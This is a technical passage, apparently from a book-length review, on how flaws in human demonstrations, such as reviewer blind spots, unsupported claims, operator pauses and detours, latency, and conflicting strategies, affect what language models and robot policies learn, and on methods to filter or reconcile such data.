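The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, so it is not the share of all "flawless" data that was faulty. CriticGPT also reports faults that don't exist, and some of these may have persuaded the reviewers. But the study found hundreds of errors that human review had passed, mostly in tasks that had nothing to do with code. The figure without criticism was probably low because the second contractor tended to overlook the same things as the first. A second reader is good at catching careless slips, but if both readers lack the same knowledge, the developer pays for a second review that doesn't remove the error.

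A model had written the answers in this test. A developer who uses similar reviewers to approve human demonstrations would face the same difficulty, and perhaps a worse one if the writers and reviewers come from the same pool. McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors usually scored their own criticisms higher than independent raters did.

### What better recruitment can fix

Careful recruitment does help. Hourly pay gives workers less reason to rush or paste answers, and more time lets them write out steps they would otherwise skip. A trial task can identify people who don't follow instructions. For many everyday requests, such as a polite message to a neighbour or a plan for a birthday party, any fluent and attentive adult can write a good answer. Bai and colleagues recommend collecting human feedback mainly on tasks that people find intuitive and familiar, and they chose ordinary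 conversation partly for this reason.

These measures help much less when workers don't know the subject. A careful worker on an hourly wage can look up an unfamiliar term, but may not recognise that a plausible explanation is wrong. The developer then needs people who already know the subject, or a way to check facts without relying on the writer.

The most direct solution is to hire skilled writers. *SQuALITY* (2022) took this approach for its dataset of long summaries, and it thanks nine writers by name for writing and reviewing the texts. According to *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), the dataset has four summaries for each of 127 short stories, which are about 7,600 tokens long. That makes 508 summaries, only 200 of which are for training. Such careful work is well suited to testing models, but training can take many more examples. OpenAI used about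 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT's demonstrations alone.

Readers also don't always prefer skilled writing. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of Anthropic's best model to the writers' replies about 57% of the time. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The model may have written better replies, or it may have learned what these particular crowdworkers liked.

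### When a skilled writer's answer is a bad target

The support operators studied by Stoianov and colleagues were professionals, but their answers still had a fault that better recruitment cannot fix. The operators answered customers' questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays people for bringing in friends. The team wanted to use these replies to train a support model based on Qwen3.6-27B, and first checked whether the model could have known what the operators knew. A program based on GPT-5.2 split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each claim with the model's knowledge base and the available customer records.

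The program found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unsupported claim or unjustified question. About half of the roughly 2,190 unsupported claims concerned customer records that were incomplete or unavailable to the model, and the rest concerned missing documents or rules of service. The program was strict by design. On a sample of 100 examples, 66% of its flags were justified, and it found 90% of the real gaps. If those rates held throughout, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 18%, not 25%. Manual review suggested that the operators' statements were actually false in at most about 5% of the cases inspected.

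A model that imitates such replies learns to state things it cannot know. Suppose an operator reads in an internal record that a customer's friend applied through the website instead of the referral link, and tells the customer that no bonus is due. A model trained on this reply may say the same to the next customer who asks about a missing bonus. To avoid this, the team had another model rewrite the replies in the operator's style, using only supported claims, and then fine-tuned Qwen on the rewritten replies. The team did not train a model on the unedited replies, so the study doesn't measure how much harm they would have done.

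The alternative was to reward individual claims. For each conversation, the model wrote eight replies, a judge scored them, and training made the above-average replies more likely. One part of the score was precision, p, the share of the model's claims that were supported by the evidence it had looked up. Another was coverage, c, the share of the operator's claims that the model's reply included. The team tried each alone and then combined them as 2pc/(p + c), which is high only when both are high. The table gives the results on 500 real conversations. The first column of figures is the percentage of text answers that a GPT-5.5 judge flagged for an unsupported statement, a distortion of the evidence or a broken rule. The second is the percentage of all outcomes that addressed the customer's need.

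| Training | Flagged answers | Need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 89.0 |
| Imitation of rewritten operator replies | 23.7 | 55.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 80.4 |
| Reward for precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 |
| Reward for covering all operator claims | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Reward for covering supported operator claims | 76.7 | 86.8 |
| Combined reward, all operator claims | 39.1 | 72.6 |
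| Combined reward, supported operator claims | 32.5 | 68.3 |
| Final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 |

Imitating the rewritten replies made the model much more cautious about facts, but it then addressed the customer's need in only 55% of cases. Stoianov and colleagues think the rewriting often removed the fact that had resolved the question, leaving a reply that was accurate but incomplete. They did not separately check whether the rewritten replies were useful, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

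Rewarding single claims shows the harm from unsupported material more directly. Including the unsupported operator claims raised the share of flagged answers by about six percentage points, whether the team rewarded coverage alone or combined it with precision. They also led the model to address slightly more customers' needs, so the claims were useful to customers even though the model couldn't verify them.

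The final reward gave precision more weight. Its main term was p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision and c is coverage of the operator's claims, lowered if the reply missed the customer's need. A fully supported reply that covers none of the operator's claims earns 0.3 under this formula and nothing under the earlier one. The team also added a small bonus for consulting the right documents, and penalties for broken rules, excessive length and errors that support specialists had found in 674 of the model's answers. These additions account for a good part of the improvement, so scoring single claims doesn't explain all of it.

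GPT-5.5 supplied scores during training and also judged the benchmark, which could favour a model trained on its scores. But three other judge models ranked the final model above the one that imitated GPT-5.5, and so did human assessors. In 800 live conversations with each model, they found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final model's answers and 5.0% of the imitating model's. In a later test with customers, the final system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bank's older rule-based bot. That comparison covers one programme at one company, and the new system also had a better knowledge base and better tools.

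The team also tried rewarding replies for resembling the operators' usual structure and tone. A judge using the operators' typical replies as the standard preferred the resulting replies to the final model's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. But in the live trial, the model with the operators' style closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the final model.

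## How an operator's skill passes into a robot's behaviour

Like the bank's support operators, a person who steers a robot can get the right result and still leave a record that teaches the wrong thing. When an operator gets the sponge into the sink, the recording also contains everything they did on the way there, and behaviour cloning treats all of it as correct.

### What a successful recording can contain

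Unpractised operators tend to stop in the middle of a movement, approach objects by a detour, and close the gripper beside an object before trying again. They also tend to move one part of the robot at a time, whereas an experienced operator turns the base, leans the torso and stretches the arm together. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) describes this habit from its own collection logs in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. The study appeared in November 2026 on a website of AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. The team runs the collection system it studies, so it can draw on more than 200,000 hours of recordings, but it also has an interest in showing that such systems matter.

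Some faults in a demonstration are hard to spot on video. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes an operator who made a humanoid robot pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. The task succeeded, but the joint readings showed that both arms were stretched almost to their limits during the handover, and that the left arm then hovered aimlessly before returning to rest. A robot that copies the overstretched handover has little room to adjust when the object is slightly further away.

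Pauses do harm in a less obvious way. Suppose ten operators bring a gripper to the same point above a nut. Nine descend immediately, and each records one frame at that point. The tenth hesitates for two seconds before descending too, which adds 60 stationary frames at 30 frames a second. The dataset now contains 60 frames where the correct action is to wait and 10 where it is to descend. A policy whose only input is the current frame will wait there forever if it always takes the most probable action. If it is instead trained to minimise squared error, it will output the average and descend at a seventh of the normal speed. A policy with some memory can do better by learning that a long wait ends in a descent.

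### Six operators and a square nut

The classic controlled test of operator skill is the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a browser. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Square task, where the robot must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, the experienced pair needed 185 time steps on average, the adequate pair 265 and the inexperienced pair 357.

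Mandlekar and colleagues trained two kinds of policy on these recordings. One was plain behaviour cloning, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. The other used a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of recent observations. The table gives the percentage of attempts at Square that succeeded.

| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Policy with memory |
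|---|---|---|---|
| Better operators | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Adequate operators | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Worse operators | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Worse and adequate | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Adequate and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

With the same number of demonstrations, plain cloning succeeded more than twice as often when it learned from the better operators as when it learned from the worse ones. The gap was smaller on an easier task, placing a can in a bin. Plain cloning's success rate on that task fell from 83.3% with the better operators to 56.7% with the worse ones, while the rate for the policy with memory fell only from 99.3% to 92.0%. An operator's clumsiness seems to lower success rates more when the task demands precision.

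The exact percentages deserve some caution. Each group had only two members, so one person's habits could shift a result considerably. The team also tested every saved version of a policy in simulation and reported the average of the best results from three training runs. A developer with a real robot can rarely test that many versions, and would usually end up with a worse one.

### Does it help to add weak demonstrations?

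Adding the worse operators' recordings to the better operators' doubled the size of the dataset. With the mixed data, the policy with memory improved from 66.0% to 73.3%, while plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, even though both policies received the same extra data and the same extra faults.

The worse operators supplied half of the mixed recordings, but theirs were almost twice as long. They therefore supplied about two-thirds of the situation–action pairs, which gave their faults more influence on training than the number of demonstrations suggests. Memory probably helped the recurrent policy account for their pauses and second attempts. Mandlekar and colleagues give a related reason why memory helps: people don't act only on what is in front of them at that moment.

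The gain of about 7 points is not large compared with the variation between training runs, but it fits a pattern. Adding the worse operators' data to the adequate operators' data also improved the policy with memory, and on the can task both additions improved it, although it had little room left to improve. With plain cloning, adding the worse data to the better data lowered performance on both tasks, while adding it to the adequate data raised performance slightly.

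For the policy with memory, adding a second hundred demonstrations from the adequate operators gave a 74.0% success rate, less than a point more than adding a hundred from the worse operators. But 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator gave 84.0%, even though those policies had only 400 time steps to finish, while the others had 500. This comparison doesn't isolate skill, because one person also works more uniformly than four, and even equally good operators may use conflicting strategies.

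A developer who already has weak recordings should therefore test whether they help before discarding them. Paying for more is harder to justify, because weak recordings are less useful for training and can cost more to collect. In the time the inexperienced operators took to record 100 demonstrations of the Square task, the experienced ones could have recorded about 193. At equal wages, each demonstration from an inexperienced operator would cost nearly twice as much.

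Offline reinforcement learning aims to sort good actions from bad automatically, using recorded successes and failures to estimate which actions work. Mandlekar and colleagues tried two such methods. On the Square task, the stronger one succeeded 32.0% of the time with the better operators' data and 5.3% with the worse operators'. The other almost never succeeded with either set of data.

In an easier test, an experienced operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. In the failures, the robot threw the can out of its workspace. The two offline methods succeeded 44.7% and 6.0% of the time, worse than plain cloning at 64.0% and the policy with memory at 70.0%. The policy with memory had been nearly perfect on this task when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone, so adding deliberate failures made it much worse. A combination of memory and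 offline learning did best, at 75.3%. These methods date from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones may do better.

### Which faults the robot repeats

Operators differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which of their faults a robot picks up. The Maniformer team varied the movements directly, in a task where a robot had to move a block with its right arm and then with its left. The team trained four policies from an existing model, π₀.₅, on 100 demonstrations each, and replaced 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the clean recordings with ones that contained pauses and detours. In the replacement recordings, the wrist's path was a third longer on average and the joints' jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 1.8 times as high.

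| | Clean demonstrations only | 80% with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path of the policy | 0.94 m | 1.13 m |
| Jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 4.21 |
| Time the policy needed | 25.3 s | 32.6 s |

The average path in the demonstrations grew by 21.5 centimetres and the policy's by 19.4, so the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance but only about 45% of the extra jerk. The difference between random and shared errors, discussed in the previous section, may explain this. Small jolts happen at different moments in different recordings and partly cancel out. A detour lasts for many frames and takes the arm to a new place, and the following frames record how the arm continues from there.

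The policy trained mostly on detours took 29% longer than the one trained on clean recordings, and even a 20% share of detours added 13%. The robot's average speed while moving changed little, so the extra time came mainly from longer paths and more waiting. Its movement also became less steady, which average jerk only partly captures. Speed peaks per metre rose from 10.8 to 19.1, and reversals of direction became about three times as frequent.

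The team suspects that this unsteadiness arises where one short run of planned actions ends and the next begins. After training on pauses and corrections, the policy's planned actions vary more in a given situation, so two successive plans may differ in speed and direction. The mismatch in speed at these joins was already much larger with 20% detours, when average jerk had barely changed. The experiment used one task and one type of policy, and some tests used only one training run, so the 90% and 45% figures may differ in other settings.

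### When the controls are to blame

A skilled operator can also produce these faults if the equipment is poor. If the video arrives 200 milliseconds late and the gripper moves at 20 centimetres a second, the gripper is 4 centimetres beyond where it appears to be. The operator overshoots, waits for the picture to catch up, and moves back. The recording shows a detour and a pause, though the operator reacted sensibly to what was on the screen.

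In a simulation by the Maniformer team, operators took about 13 seconds on average to bring the robot's hand to a 2-centimetre target. With 200 milliseconds of added delay they took 26 seconds, and with 800 milliseconds about 62. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds made little further difference. Each condition had only ten trials, but the effect is large.

Engineers can easily overlook the delay between an operator's command and the robot's movement if they measure only how long their software takes to run. A filter that smooths the operator's hand movements may take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute, yet make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds, because the smoothed signal still depends on where the hand was earlier. The team therefore recommends measuring the full time from command to movement, including the video delay.

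Awkward controls can also make an expert work like a novice. In one set-up, operators steered every body part with the same hand controllers and had to switch between modes, so they couldn't lean and reach at once. Picking an item off the floor and putting it on a table behind the robot took a median of 35.7 seconds over 30 trials. When software moved the waist automatically, the time fell to 26.7 seconds, and when the operator's headset also steered the base and head, it fell to 16.7 seconds. The time to wipe two spots on a table fell similarly, from 27.0 to 15.3 seconds.

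Another common source of pauses is a control scheme that works like a computer mouse. When the operator's hand reaches the edge of its comfortable range, she disconnects it from the robot, moves it back and reconnects. Meanwhile the robot stands still, though nothing in the task requires it to. The alternative, tying each hand position to a fixed robot position, gives smoother recordings but limits the operator's reach. The team prefers the fixed scheme for large, continuous movements, and the mouse-like scheme for work in a small area or when operators often change their posture.

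Contact with objects causes a different problem. A door handle moves along an arc, and an operator's hand never follows that arc exactly. A stiff robot follows the hand's path as closely as it can and pulls against the hinge, while a compliant one gives way a little. The team had an experienced operator do each of four tasks 30 times under each kind of control. Every attempt succeeded with compliant control. Stiff control also succeeded every time at stacking blocks, which involves little sustained contact, but in only 83% of attempts at opening a door, 80% at wiping a whiteboard and 87% at carrying a box with two hands. In sample recordings of the door task, compliance cut the peak force from 120 to 35 newtons.

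The robot's shape can also force detours. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, the humanoid arms the team modelled could reach at best 55% of the positions and point a tool in only 41% of the directions tested. An operator who needs to point the tool in a direction the arm can't manage has to shift the robot's torso or base first. A company that judges operators by speed or success should check for all these causes before it replaces anyone.

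### Practice and feedback

Operators get much faster with practice. According to the Maniformer team's logs, six operators who worked continuously with screens handled between about 180 and 400 items an hour at first. After five to seven weeks they handled 790 to 1,030, or 2 to 4.5 times as many. There was no comparison group, and the team did not train policies on the early and late recordings to see how much the robots gained. Even so, a company that replaces its operators every few weeks would go through the slow period again with each new group.

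Feedback may shorten that period. The system that Narayanan and colleagues built at Siemens reviews each recording as soon as it ends. One language model estimates the task's progress from images taken every 2.5 seconds. Other software checks the robot's data for stalls, jerky motion, commands near their limits and "gripper chatter", which is rapid opening and closing. A second language model then writes advice for the operator. After a failed handover, for example, the advice may be to grasp the object at the very edge and leave room for the other hand.

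The system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 72 successes in 100 recordings that an expert had also judged. It missed failures mainly when something blocked the camera or the error was very small. The advice arrived 43 seconds after a typical recording ended, or about 20 seconds if the analysis started while the operator was still working. An expert needed only 15 seconds per recording, so the system's advantage is that it doesn't require an expert beside every robot.

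Three novices then tried the system. On the handover task, the one who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who did not. With so few people, the difference could easily reflect natural ability. An attempt counted as successful if it contained no more than three errors, which also favours the system, because the novice with feedback was learning to avoid the kinds of error it detects. That novice averaged 51 seconds per attempt, while one of the others averaged 45. The team did not train a policy on the data, so whether the advice leads to better robots is untested.

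### Scoring and filtering recordings

A company can also remove its operators' faults from the recordings afterwards, without changing how the operators work. Discarding whole recordings is simple but wasteful, because a slow one may contain an excellent grasp. It can also miss faults, such as a fumble in a quick recording. *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley, Stanford and the robotics company XDOF, describes a way to score short segments instead.

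One team trains a model on fast, successful recordings that software plays back at varying speeds and sometimes in reverse. Without any hand labelling, the model learns to estimate how far each frame lies from the first one in the original recording. On an ordinary recording, hesitation then resembles slow motion, and a dropped shirt resembles reverse playback. A score of 1 means the task is advancing at the average pace of the reference recordings, 0 means it has stalled, and a negative score means it is going backwards. The team keeps a one-second run of actions only if the score at its end is above 1, and gives faster progress more weight in training.

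Yu and colleagues tested this on folding crumpled T-shirts. All their demonstrations ended in success, and they sorted them into three datasets, each with a higher limit on demonstration length. Each policy made 20 attempts to fold a shirt, with four minutes per attempt.

| Longest recording admitted | Hours of data | Successes, all data | Successes, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 36 | 20 | 20 |
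| 90 seconds | 71 | 2 | 19 |
| 120 seconds | 140 | 0 | 14 |

The larger datasets still contained all the fast recordings that had been enough for 20 successes. Adding recordings of slower successes made plain cloning fail almost completely, a much stronger effect than any in robomimic. The time limit explains part of the drop, since the two remaining successes took 199 seconds on average. But the robot also often got stuck making tiny adjustments without making progress until time ran out. Filtering helped even with the fast recordings, cutting the average time from 114 to 64 seconds.

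When the team removed only the obvious mistakes, keeping every segment with a positive score, 97% of the data for the 90-second set remained, and the policy succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts. Most of the harm apparently came from stretches in which the operator made slow progress.

Other filters also help, though comparisons depend on how much data each one removes. In one test on real shirts, the new method succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts and an existing filter called DemInf in 18, while two others, SCIZOR and SARM, succeeded in only two each. But SCIZOR and SARM had kept about two-thirds of the data, while the new method and DemInf had kept about one-third. The team therefore ran a simulated task, putting bottles in a bin, in which every filter kept 31.5% of the data.

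| Data selection | Bottles per hour |
|---|---|
| No filter | 237 |
| Random selection | 230 |
| SARM | 265 |
| SCIZOR | 270 |
| DemInf | 271 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 290 |

With equal amounts of data, the gap between the new method and the best existing filter shrank to about 7%. Random selection did slightly worse than no filter, so using less data doesn't help on its own. XDOF supplied the demonstrations, computing power and robots for the project, and the tests outside simulation used one type of robot. However, the team has published the simulation data and code so that others can check that part.

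Filtering may remove moments that the robot needs to learn from, such as when the operator recovers slowly from a mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method keeps useful recoveries. Discarding wrongly labelled recordings can also make a robot worse at part of a task. In *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) gave 30% of a set of recordings the wrong instruction, such as "pick" for a demonstration of placing. A robot trained on the uncorrected data placed objects successfully in 50% of 20 attempts. When software removed the suspicious recordings, the success rate for placing fell to 40%, although the average over all four stages of the task rose. When the software corrected the instructions and kept the movements, the rate for placing rose to 65%. The samples are small, but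 Holk and colleagues plausibly suggest that the discarded recordings contained good movements that the robot needed to see.

### Crowd data first, expert data last

A developer can keep clumsy recordings for early training and finish with better ones. For *RoboCrowd* (2024), Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors steer it with a pair of leader arms. The tutorial took less than a minute, and visitors could keep any sweets they picked up. 231 people recorded 817 sessions, spending 54% of the time on the set tasks and 36% playing, such as by trying to unwrap the sweets. The researchers scored each stretch of movement for smoothness and repeated attempts.

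They also collected between 30 and 100 expert demonstrations for each of six tasks and compared three ways of training. One used only the expert data, another mixed in the visitors' recordings of the same task, and the third trained on the mixture first and then on the expert data alone. The table shows success rates in 40 trials for the first four tasks and a score out of 100 for the two longer ones.

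| Task | Expert data only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, second scene | 20.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Dispense a jelly bean into a cup | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take a Hi-Chew from a zip bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Mixing the visitors' data with the experts' made the robot worse on four of the six tasks. Visitors often grasped at a sweet several times or picked up several at once, and nothing in the mixed training favoured the experts' way. Training on expert data last gave better results than expert data alone on four tasks, with a gain of 20 points on one. Some of the smaller differences mean little, since 37.5% and 42.5% are 15 and 17 successes out of 40. The two-stage order resembles pretraining followed by SFT in language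 models. The early stage can teach the policy how the arms and objects behave, and the last stage shifts its behaviour towards the experts'.

Training that ended with expert data clearly failed on the jelly-bean task, scoring 19.7 against 48.9 for expert data alone. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that visitors had approached this task in especially varied ways. Ending with good data therefore doesn't always undo the effects of earlier data.

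The crowd data also helped with a task that no visitor had tried, opening a zip bag full of tools. The team trained one policy on 50 expert demonstrations alone, and a second on the visitors' attempts to open the bag of sweets and then on the same 50 demonstrations. The second policy slid the tool bag open in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for the first.

Visitors who looked at the leaderboard recorded more demonstrations than other visitors, and their demonstrations were better on average. Because they chose to look, the leaderboard may have attracted keen people more than it improved anyone's skill at operating the robot. Visitors also spent about four times as long on the zip-bag task as on picking the same sweet from an open bin. Difficulty seems to have attracted these volunteers, although it makes a task unattractive to people paid per demonstration.

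## What a model learns when demonstrators disagree

Demonstrations can conflict even when each one is good, so the differences between the café visitors' attempts at the jelly-bean task may have harmed the policy as much as any clumsiness did.

Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle. Half the operators steer left, which the log records as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A policy trained with squared error has to output one number, a, and its average loss is

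½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The loss is smallest at a = 0, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle. Steering left, as half the operators did, gives a loss of 2, twice the loss for crashing. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), a paper on smaller robot policies, calls this "mode-averaging" and attributes suboptimal or unsafe behaviour to it. An uneven split only moves the average. If 70% of operators steer right, the output with the lowest loss is 0.4, and the robot may still clip the obstacle. Adding more recordings with the same split doesn't change that output.

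Some teams use the absolute error instead of the squared error. If half the demonstrators choose −1 and half choose +1, every output from −1 to +1 then has the same loss, so training doesn't push the model away from the middle. If the split is uneven, the loss is smallest at the majority's action.

### Copying the split

A policy can avoid the average by giving each option its own probability. If p is the probability of steering left, the likelihood loss is

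−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms). Training can't lower it further, because the recordings are evenly split. With a 90/10 split the minimum would be 0.325, and with unanimous operators it would be 0. An engineer who sees the loss level off therefore can't tell from that number alone whether the model still has something to learn or the operators disagree. The policy also needs a distribution that can have two peaks. With a single bell curve of fixed width, it would again learn the average action, because minimizing that loss is equivalent to minimizing squared error.

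If the policy chooses a side once per run, it passes the obstacle on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half, and both work. If it chooses again at each step, it may change sides midway. Suppose the camera image looks the same to the policy for five steps. The chance that five independent choices agree is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%, so in the other 94% of runs the robot changes direction at least once in front of the obstacle. Once it is clearly on one side, the recordings from there only show people continuing on that side. But a robot that acts 50 times a second can make many choices before then.

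In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) show this with a robot that must push a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. One earlier method failed to commit to a side, while two others favoured the same side.

### Disagreement in written answers

The same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose 100 annotators are asked about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and 70 answer while 30 decline. A model trained on their responses minimizes its loss by declining 30% of the time. Each user then gets an answer or a refusal by chance, although no annotator decided at random. The model reproduces differences in length, hedging and the use of bullet points in the same way.

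A language model is less likely than a single-step robot policy to switch midway from one demonstrator's approach to another's, because it predicts each token from all the text so far. If it has begun with "Sorry, but", the only examples in its training data that begin that way are refusals. A later choice, such as whether to add a warning, stays open until the model reaches it.

A model that always picks the most probable token may not do what most annotators did. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators decline, all beginning with "Sorry", and the other 60 answer, split evenly among three opening words. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.40 and each of the other words 0.20, so it always declines.

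### Planning ahead, and a hidden variable for style

Even one person's demonstrations vary. For *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a single operator recorded every human demonstration of a set of delicate two-armed tasks. When this person passed a piece of tape from one gripper to the other in mid-air, the handover happened in a different place each time. The team's method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), deals with such variation.

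First, the policy predicts a run of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action. The team recorded 50 steps a second, so a chunk of 100 covers two seconds, and a recording of 400 to 700 steps requires only four to seven decisions. That leaves fewer chances for the policy to change sides or for small errors to build up. Chunks also help with pauses, since the policy can learn a wait and the movement after it as one plan. Average success across two simulated tasks rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, when the robot acted on few new observations. This test can't show how much of the gain came from changing sides less often.

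Chunks don't prevent averaging, because the mean of a path around the left of an obstacle and a path around the right still runs into it. ACT therefore also uses a hidden variable, z, a short list of numbers that describes the style of a recording. During training, an extra network, the encoder, compresses the operator's actions and the joint positions into z. The policy receives z together with the camera images and joint positions, and is trained to reproduce the actions. In the obstacle example, a number in z could be negative for left and positive for right, so the policy could learn to reproduce both routes instead of averaging them.

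The encoder could also cheat by packing every detail of the recording into z. To limit this, the loss has a second term:

L = reconstruction error + β · D_KL(q(z | a, o) ‖ N(0, I))

q is the encoder's distribution for z, given the actions a and joint positions o. D_KL measures how far q is from a standard bell curve, and a larger β reduces the information z carries. When the robot works alone, there is no recording to encode, so the team discards the encoder and sets z to 0, the middle of the bell curve. The policy then produces one plan for each situation instead of choosing at random.

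Zhao and colleagues tested the hidden variable, z, by removing it. With training on human demonstrations of the two simulated tasks, the average success rate fell from 35.3% to 2%. With training on demonstrations by a hand-written program, which always does the same thing in the same situation, removing z made almost no difference. This is good evidence that z helps with human variation in particular. But the variation came from one person, so the test doesn't show how well z works when several people use different methods. The formula doesn't guarantee that z = 0 produces one of the demonstrated routes rather than a blend of them.

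### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy builds its plan out of random noise. In training, software takes a recorded run of actions, adds noise to it, and has a network predict the noise. The loss is

L = (ε − ε_θ(o, a + ε, k))²

where ε is the added noise, ε_θ the network's prediction, o the observation, a the recorded actions and k a number that indicates the noise level. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

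This is a squared error again, so the policy still nearly averages left and right in the early steps. Suppose half the operators' actions are −1 and half are +1, and the noisy value is currently 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, either action could easily have produced this value, and the best estimate of the original action is about 0.2. If the standard deviation is only 0.3, +1 is about 85 times as likely as −1, and the best estimate is 0.98. As the noise level falls, the plan moves away from the middle and settles on one side. The side depends on the random starting point and on small random changes that the policy adds along the way.

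Chi and colleagues also have the policy plan several actions at once and carry out some of them before planning again. In the block-pushing example, the policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. Across 15 tasks, the method beat the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. That figure reflects all of the method's advantages, including stable training, so it doesn't measure how much handling disagreement contributed. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that robot policies increasingly use diffusion or a related technique called flow matching to cope with varied human demonstrations.

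A flexible policy still needs enough examples of each method. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a policy with memory on 25 demonstrations of one operator putting a hammer in a drawer. It succeeded in 43% of simulated attempts. Adding five demonstrations from a second operator cut the success rate to 9%, while adding five from a different operator instead raised it slightly, to 48%. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the retrained policy mostly follows the first operator but copies the new one in a few situations, sometimes with disastrous results. The study predates diffusion policies, which may cope better.

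### Consistent actions in varied situations

Since flexible policies don't fully solve the problem, a developer may want to measure disagreement in the data. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) separate two properties that people often group together as "quality". Action consistency is how predictable the demonstrator's action is in a given situation. They measure it by entropy, averaged over situations. In a single situation, an even split between left and right scores 0.693 and unanimity scores 0. State diversity is the range of situations the recordings cover.

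Developers want demonstrations that are consistent and cover many situations, but improving one tends to worsen the other. If everyone follows the same path, the actions are consistent, but a robot that drifts off the path has no example of how to return. Hiring more operators or letting them improvise covers more situations, but it also adds conflicting actions in situations the data already covered.

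Disagreement early in a task matters most because everything afterwards depends on it. Belkhale and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the robot's situations can drift from the demonstrator's. The limit weights a mismatch between their actions at step t of a T-step task by (T − t)/T. In a 100-step task, a mismatch at the start counts ten times as much as the same mismatch at step 90.

They then tested where diversity should come from. A program demonstrated two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and placing the square nut from the robomimic study. In some recordings they added random noise to the program's actions, and in others they disturbed the resulting movement. They matched the amounts so that both kinds covered a similar range of situations. Disturbing the movement generally improved the policy, until the data became too thinly spread. Noise in the actions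 did much more damage when there were few recordings, but largely averaged out when there were many.

If something pushes the robot off course, the next recorded action is a correct recovery, but if the operator's hand shakes, the log records the shake as the right thing to do. A developer can therefore vary the starting positions and disturb the robot while asking operators to respond in the same way.

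Consistency is harder to measure in human data. Belkhale and colleagues trained policies on square-nut demonstrations from the better and worse robomimic operators. The policies succeeded in 36% and 2% of attempts, respectively, even though the two groups had almost the same action variance, 0.062 and 0.061. The researchers noticed that the worse operators grasped the nut in different places. A measure computed one moment at a time can miss such differences, because the choice of grasp shows up over a longer stretch of the demonstration.

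### Asking for compatible demonstrations

Gandhi and colleagues try to prevent conflicts during recording. They first train five networks on one operator's demonstrations. When a new operator acts, software checks whether the five networks agree on what to do. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the situation is new to the policy and any action is welcome. Otherwise the software scores the action by

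M = 1 − min((â − a)² / λ, 1)

where â is the action the networks predict, a is the new operator's action, and λ is the squared difference at which the score reaches 0. On the square-nut task λ is 0.4, so an action with a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75.

New operators first watch five examples of the existing style. While they record, a light shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The software rejects a demonstration if more than 5% of its actions score 0. It then shows the operator the three worst stretches next to a similar demonstration from the first operator. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

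| Task | New operators | First operator's data only | Plus unguided data | Plus guided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
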